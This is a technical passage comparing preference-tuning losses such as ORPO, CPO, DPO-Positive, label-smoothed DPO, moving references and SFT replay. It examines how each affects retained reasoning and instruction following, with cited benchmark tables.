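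The resemblance is only partial, because the chosen answer was the best of five samples, not a random one. More importantly, the loss covers only the prompts in the preference data. A reasoning chain for a maths problem outside that data will probably become more likely if the chosen answers contain similar worked steps, but if they are short chat replies, it could become more or less likely.

### ORPO and similar losses

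ORPO, which has no reference model, includes an SFT loss by design:

L = −log p_w − λ · log σ( log[ p_w / (1 − p_w) ] − log[ p_l / (1 − p_l) ] )

Here p_w and p_l are the exponentials of the average log probability per token of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is a length-normalised SFT loss, and minimising the second raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

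Meng and colleagues tested three other reference-free losses with an SFT term. CPO is the DPO loss without its reference model, plus an SFT loss. RRHF and SLiC-HF use a ranking term that falls to zero once the chosen answer is far enough ahead. The table gives GSM8K scores for the four starting models and, in the last column, the AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama-3-Instruct:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Average change from SFT | AlpacaEval 2 |
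|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 | – | 26.0 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 | +2.5 | 28.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 | +1.3 | 26.9 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 | +0.6 | 28.9 |
| RRHF | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 | −7.7 | 31.3 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 | −8.3 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 | −11.0 | 44.7 |

Comparing CPO with DPO roughly shows the effect of replacing the reference model with an SFT loss. CPO scored 8 to 18 points higher than DPO on GSM8K in three settings and less than 2 points lower in the fourth. But with Llama-3-Instruct, CPO gained 3 points on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO gained 14.

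Part of CPO's advantage in arithmetic may come from how little it learned from the preferences. CPO used a λ of 1 and a β of at most 0.1, so the SFT term multiplies every chosen token's gradient by 1, while the preference term multiplies it by less than 0.1. The training is therefore mostly SFT on the chosen answers.

ORPO's later results are harder to explain that way. When Meng and colleagues ranked the Llama-3-Instruct answers with a better reward model, ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score rose to 38.1 and its GSM8K score was 66.7, only 2 points below the starting model. RRHF, which also has an SFT term, had nearly the same chat score, 37.9, but lost 10 points on GSM8K. A method with an SFT term can therefore improve chat quality a fair amount with little loss of arithmetic, but the term doesn't guarantee that result.

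In a different experiment, ORPO did badly at following instructions. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and tested them on IFEval. ORPO scored between 49.5 and 52.6, compared with 60.6 to 71.9 for DPO. On two of the models, ORPO's scores also varied widely between random seeds, with standard deviations of 6 and 7.5 points, which suggests unstable training.

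### A floor under the chosen answer

DPO-Positive, the remedy that Pal and colleagues proposed for falling chosen likelihoods, keeps the reference model and gives it a second job. The loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ Δ − λ · max( 0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_w | x) ) ] )

The extra term is zero while the chosen answer is at least as likely as it is under the reference model. Below that point, it reduces the margin between the chosen and rejected log-ratios. Suppose β is 0.1 and λ is 5. If the log-ratios are +15 for the chosen answer and −15 for the rejected one, the gradient weight is 0.05, as in ordinary DPO. If they are −5 and −35, ordinary DPO gives the same weight, but the extra term subtracts 25 from the margin of 30, which raises the weight to 0.38. In this second case, the update also puts six times as much weight on raising the chosen answer's log-probability as on lowering the rejected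 one's.

Meng and colleagues report that this method maintained performance on maths tasks, and they suggest adding it to SimPO. That would bring back the reference model and the computation and memory it needs. The floor also applies only to answers in the preference pairs, so it doesn't directly protect reasoning chains outside them.

### An SFT loss for long reasoning chains

In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined DPO with an SFT loss on a model that had already learned long reasoning chains. They used two larger models to build trees of possible solution steps, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on paths that reached the right answer. For DPO, they paired correct paths with incorrect ones.

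Plain DPO did serious damage, so they added four remedies, each on top of the previous ones. The first used the shortest correct solutions as chosen answers. The second was conservative DPO, which smooths the preference labels. The third was the SFT loss, with the same weight as the DPO loss, and the fourth masked the opening tokens that both answers shared. The instruction-following test is a benchmark called Multi-IF:

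| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500 problems left unanswered | Instruction following in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 87.4 | 51.4 | 5.4% | 76.6 |
| DPO | 86.2 | 41.8 | 31.8% | 6.3 |
| + shortest solutions | 86.8 | 28.0 | 46.4% | 44.7 |
| + smoothed labels | 87.5 | 48.6 | 15.0% | 66.4 |
| + SFT loss | 86.8 | 48.6 | 8.6% | 78.9 |
| + masking | 87.2 | 51.0 | 5.8% | 77.2 |

After DPO, the model often repeated itself or kept reconsidering its work until it reached its length limit. On the English instruction-following test, it gave no answer 91% of the time. The reference model did not prevent this, even though every preference pair contained worked reasoning. *Sequent-Prover* reported the opposite result from DPO on reasoning traces, so including reasoning in the pairs is not enough to guarantee that DPO avoids this failure.

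The MATH-500 score fell because the DPO model left more answers unfinished. The SFT model finished 473 of the 500 problems and got 54% of those right, while the DPO model finished only 341 but got 61% of them right. The problems the DPO model finished were probably easier on average, but there is no sign that its reasoning steps had become less accurate.

The SFT loss had no effect on the MATH-500 score, which smoothed labels had already brought back to 48.6. It mainly helped the model finish its answers more often, and instruction following rose by 12.5 points to slightly above the SFT model's level. The MATH-500 score stayed between 48.0 and 50.0 when Yin and colleagues varied the SFT weight from 0.5 to 2. Because they combined the remedies, the results don't show what an SFT loss would do when added to plain DPO.

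Masking the opening tokens that two answers share changes nothing in the DPO loss, because those tokens have the same log probabilities in both answers and already cancel in Δ. The further gain of 2.4 points on MATH-500 must therefore have come through the SFT loss or by chance, so the masking step gives a rough idea of the noise.

### Replaying the SFT data

An SFT loss on chosen answers can't protect reasoning chains that the preference data lack. Fernando and colleagues address this gap by training on the original SFT examples and the preference pairs together. Their aim is to minimise

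λ · L_DPO + (1 − λ) · L_SFT

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Computing both losses at every update takes much more memory, so their method ALRIGHT picks one at random each time, DPO with probability λ and SFT otherwise. With λ at 0.8, about 800 of 1,000 updates use preference pairs and 200 use SFT examples. A second method, MAXRIGHT, adapts the choice to the current state of the two objectives.

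Replay can restore a forgotten behaviour, which DPO's gradient weight cannot do. The SFT gradient on a token grows as the token's probability falls. Suppose each preference update lowers the log probability of a reasoning chain by 0.01 nats. With four preference updates for every SFT update, each SFT update must restore 0.04 nats to offset the loss. If it restores less at first, the chain becomes less likely and the SFT gradient grows, so the two effects may eventually balance.

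Joint training raised the MMLU score of Llama 3 8B by up to 3% and its win rate on the preference task, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, by up to 31%, compared with training in two separate stages. Neither result measures reasoning chains. Fernando and colleagues also prove that ALRIGHT converges to the chosen balance between the two losses. A good balance does not guarantee that the model keeps an ability, but replay at least trains on the behaviour developers want to keep.

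The main obstacle is access to the SFT data, which the developers of many downloadable models have not released. Answers sampled from the SFT model before preference training could be used instead. By the identity above, training on them would penalise the policy for giving low probability to answers the SFT model was likely to write, on any prompts the developer chose, including maths problems.

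### Smoothed preference labels

Conservative DPO, the second remedy that Yin and colleagues tried, treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε:

L = −(1 − ε) · log σ(βΔ) − ε · log σ(−βΔ)

This has the same effect as slight disagreement between raters, so the best value of Δ is finite. It is 29 nats when β is 0.1 and ε is 0.05.

Xu and colleagues measured this effect by flipping some of the labels in a set of maths preference pairs. DPO's average margin reached 1,041 nats with no labels flipped, 114 with 5% flipped, and 64 with 20% flipped. The theory predicted about 29 nats at 5% and 14 at 20%, so it was right that the margin falls as more labels are flipped, but its values were too low.

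The first of these margins suggests that DPO's shrinking gradient weight may not stop the margin from growing. A pair's weight is almost zero at a margin of 100 nats, yet the average margin reached ten times that, probably because updates on other pairs kept increasing it. The runs made several passes over only 500 problems, so the effect is probably smaller in the usual single pass.

Xu and colleagues also added label smoothing to SimPO, with ε at 0.05, β at 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5, and called the result TPO-S. It had the highest average IFEval score on all three models in their comparison, beating SimPO by 0.3, 0.5 and 2.6 points, although the 0.3-point gap was within the noise. They present this as support for the finite target that smoothing creates.

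That explanation is doubtful. Because SimPO's score is an average per token, these settings put the target gap between chosen and rejected responses at about 30 nats per token. At that gap, each rejected token would be trillions of times less likely than a chosen one. At ordinary gaps, smoothing only shrinks the gradient by about a tenth, and Adam would mostly cancel that. The gains may come from other differences in the settings. With β at 2, the same smoothing and a γ of 1 would put the target near 2 nats per token, which a policy might reach.

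### Changing the reference during training

Developers can update the reference model during training instead of adding a term to the loss. The TR-DPO method either replaces the reference with the current policy after a set number of updates or gradually blends the policy's weights into the reference.

Replacing the reference model with the current policy resets every log-ratio to zero. In the earlier example, where the SFT model misranks a pair by 40 nats, DPO's weight on the pair fades while the rejected answer is still 10 nats ahead. Replacing the reference at that point returns the weight to 0.5, and a further shift of 30 nats toward the chosen answer puts it ahead. Each replacement therefore allows more drift from the SFT model.

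Blending has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues derive an ideal reference that lies between the starting model π₀ and the current policy π:

π_ref(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 − α) · π(y | x)^α

Substituting this into the DPO loss turns βΔ into (1 − α) · βΔ, with Δ measured from the starting model. With β at 0.1 and α at 0.9, the gradient weight at a shift of 30 nats is 0.43 instead of 0.05, the same as if β were 0.01. When α is 1, the reference is always the current policy and the weight stays at 0.5, which is close to the unweighted training that made Rafailov and colleagues' model degenerate. TR-DPO blends weights rather than probabilities, so the match is approximate, but a moving reference still holds the policy less closely to the SFT model, much as a smaller β does.

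Pre-DPO changes the reference only once. It trains the SFT model on the preference pairs, keeps the result as a guiding reference, then trains the original SFT model again with it. Pairs whose margin rose in the first run start the second with a weight above 0.5, and pairs whose margin fell start below 0.5. The second run therefore concentrates on pairs the model learned in the first. Like a stronger reference model, the guiding reference draws the policy away from the SFT model. Liu, Liu and Cohan ran a similar test with a DPO-trained reference, and the AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only half a point. They did not measure retained abilities.

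AlphaDPO adds a reference model back to a SimPO-like loss but, as described earlier, uses it in a way that encourages drift. In tests by Jang and colleagues, the model's GSM8K and MMLU-Redux scores fell more with AlphaDPO than with SimPO.

### The case against a frozen reference

Xu and colleagues argue that a frozen reference becomes outdated, because learning slows as the policy moves away from it. The slowdown they criticize comes from the shrinking gradient weight that also limits drift.

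Their formal argument does not show that the reference causes extra slowing. They acknowledge that SimPO's weight also falls as its gap grows. A frozen reference contributes only a constant to each pair, as SimPO's target margin does, so freezing it does not give DPO the further source of decay they claim. DPO differs from SimPO because its weight can shrink while a pair is still misranked.

Their main experiment fits this explanation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on pairs of its own maths answers and replaced the DPO reference at different intervals:

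| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO, frozen reference | 50% |
| DPO, new reference every 2,000 updates | 68% |
| DPO, new reference every 1,000 updates | 71% |
| DPO, new reference every 500 updates | 71% |
| DPO, new reference every 200 updates | 73% |
| SimPO | 75% |

"Accuracy" here appears to mean the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the correct answer a higher log probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. This is different from the share of problems the model solves, and a model that ranks answers better does not always produce better ones. SimPO has an advantage on this measure because it directly trains something close to it.

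The advantage nearly disappeared when Xu and colleagues used the usual order, SFT on UltraChat and then preference training on UltraFeedback. On the DeepSeek model, every method ranked between 49.0% and 49.6% of pairs correctly. On a Ministral model, SimPO reached 51.2% and DPO 48.0%. Xu and colleagues attribute the narrow range on the DeepSeek model to a strong SFT model that left little to learn. Scores this close to chance suggest instead that none of the methods had learned to rank these pairs.

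IFEval is more informative because it tests what the models write. SimPO scored higher than DPO on all three models, by 1.4, 0.3 and 2.0 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to removing the reference model, but SimPO's other two changes could also explain the gain. Still, the results show that training without a reference model need not harm instruction following.

The same study has the strongest evidence that a reference limits drift. During training on 500 maths problems, SimPO's divergence from the starting model grew 214-fold, while DPO's grew 2.6-fold. The claim that SimPO "diverges 82× more" is the ratio of these growth factors, not of the final divergences. The ratio was about 180 on the full set of maths problems and 18 on GSM8K. Both methods apparently trained a small set of added weights at the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵. SimPO's developers recommend much lower rates for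 training the full model, so these figures may be a poor guide to how far SimPO drifts as they used it.

### Costs and effects compared

These methods differ in what they hold in place. A reference model ties the policy to earlier probabilities, an SFT loss or replay ties it to examples, and a low learning rate limits the size of each step. The scores in this table come from different experiments and support only rough comparisons:

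| Method | What it holds in place | Extra cost | Measured effect on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a frozen reference | Probability margins in the training pairs | One pass of the reference model over the pairs | GSM8K fell by 8.3 points on average in four settings |
| SimPO with an SFT loss | Chosen answers | Almost none | GSM8K 64.1 instead of 55.7; 68.7 before training |
| ORPO | Chosen answers | None | GSM8K rose by 2.5 points on average in four settings |
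| DPO-Positive | A minimum probability for chosen answers | Same as DPO | Maths performance held, according to Meng and colleagues |
| Joint training | SFT examples | Access to the SFT data | MMLU up to 3% higher than with separate stages, which is not a test of reasoning chains |
| Smoothed labels in DPO | A finite margin for each pair | None | MATH-500 48.6 instead of 28.0, after an earlier change had lowered it |
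| Updated reference | Margins relative to a recent policy | New reference probabilities after each update | Better ranking of maths answers; no clear measure of problems solved |
| SimPO at half the learning rate | Size of each update | None | GSM8K 77.0 instead of 57.4; 78.5 before training |

A lower learning rate is the only one of these methods that reduces side effects on every ability, including those that no training example uses. However, it slows wanted changes just as much, and the best rate differs between models. Joint training protects a narrower range of behaviour, but it can restore a reasoning chain that preference training has begun to weaken. Developers can use both methods, with or without a reference model in the loss.
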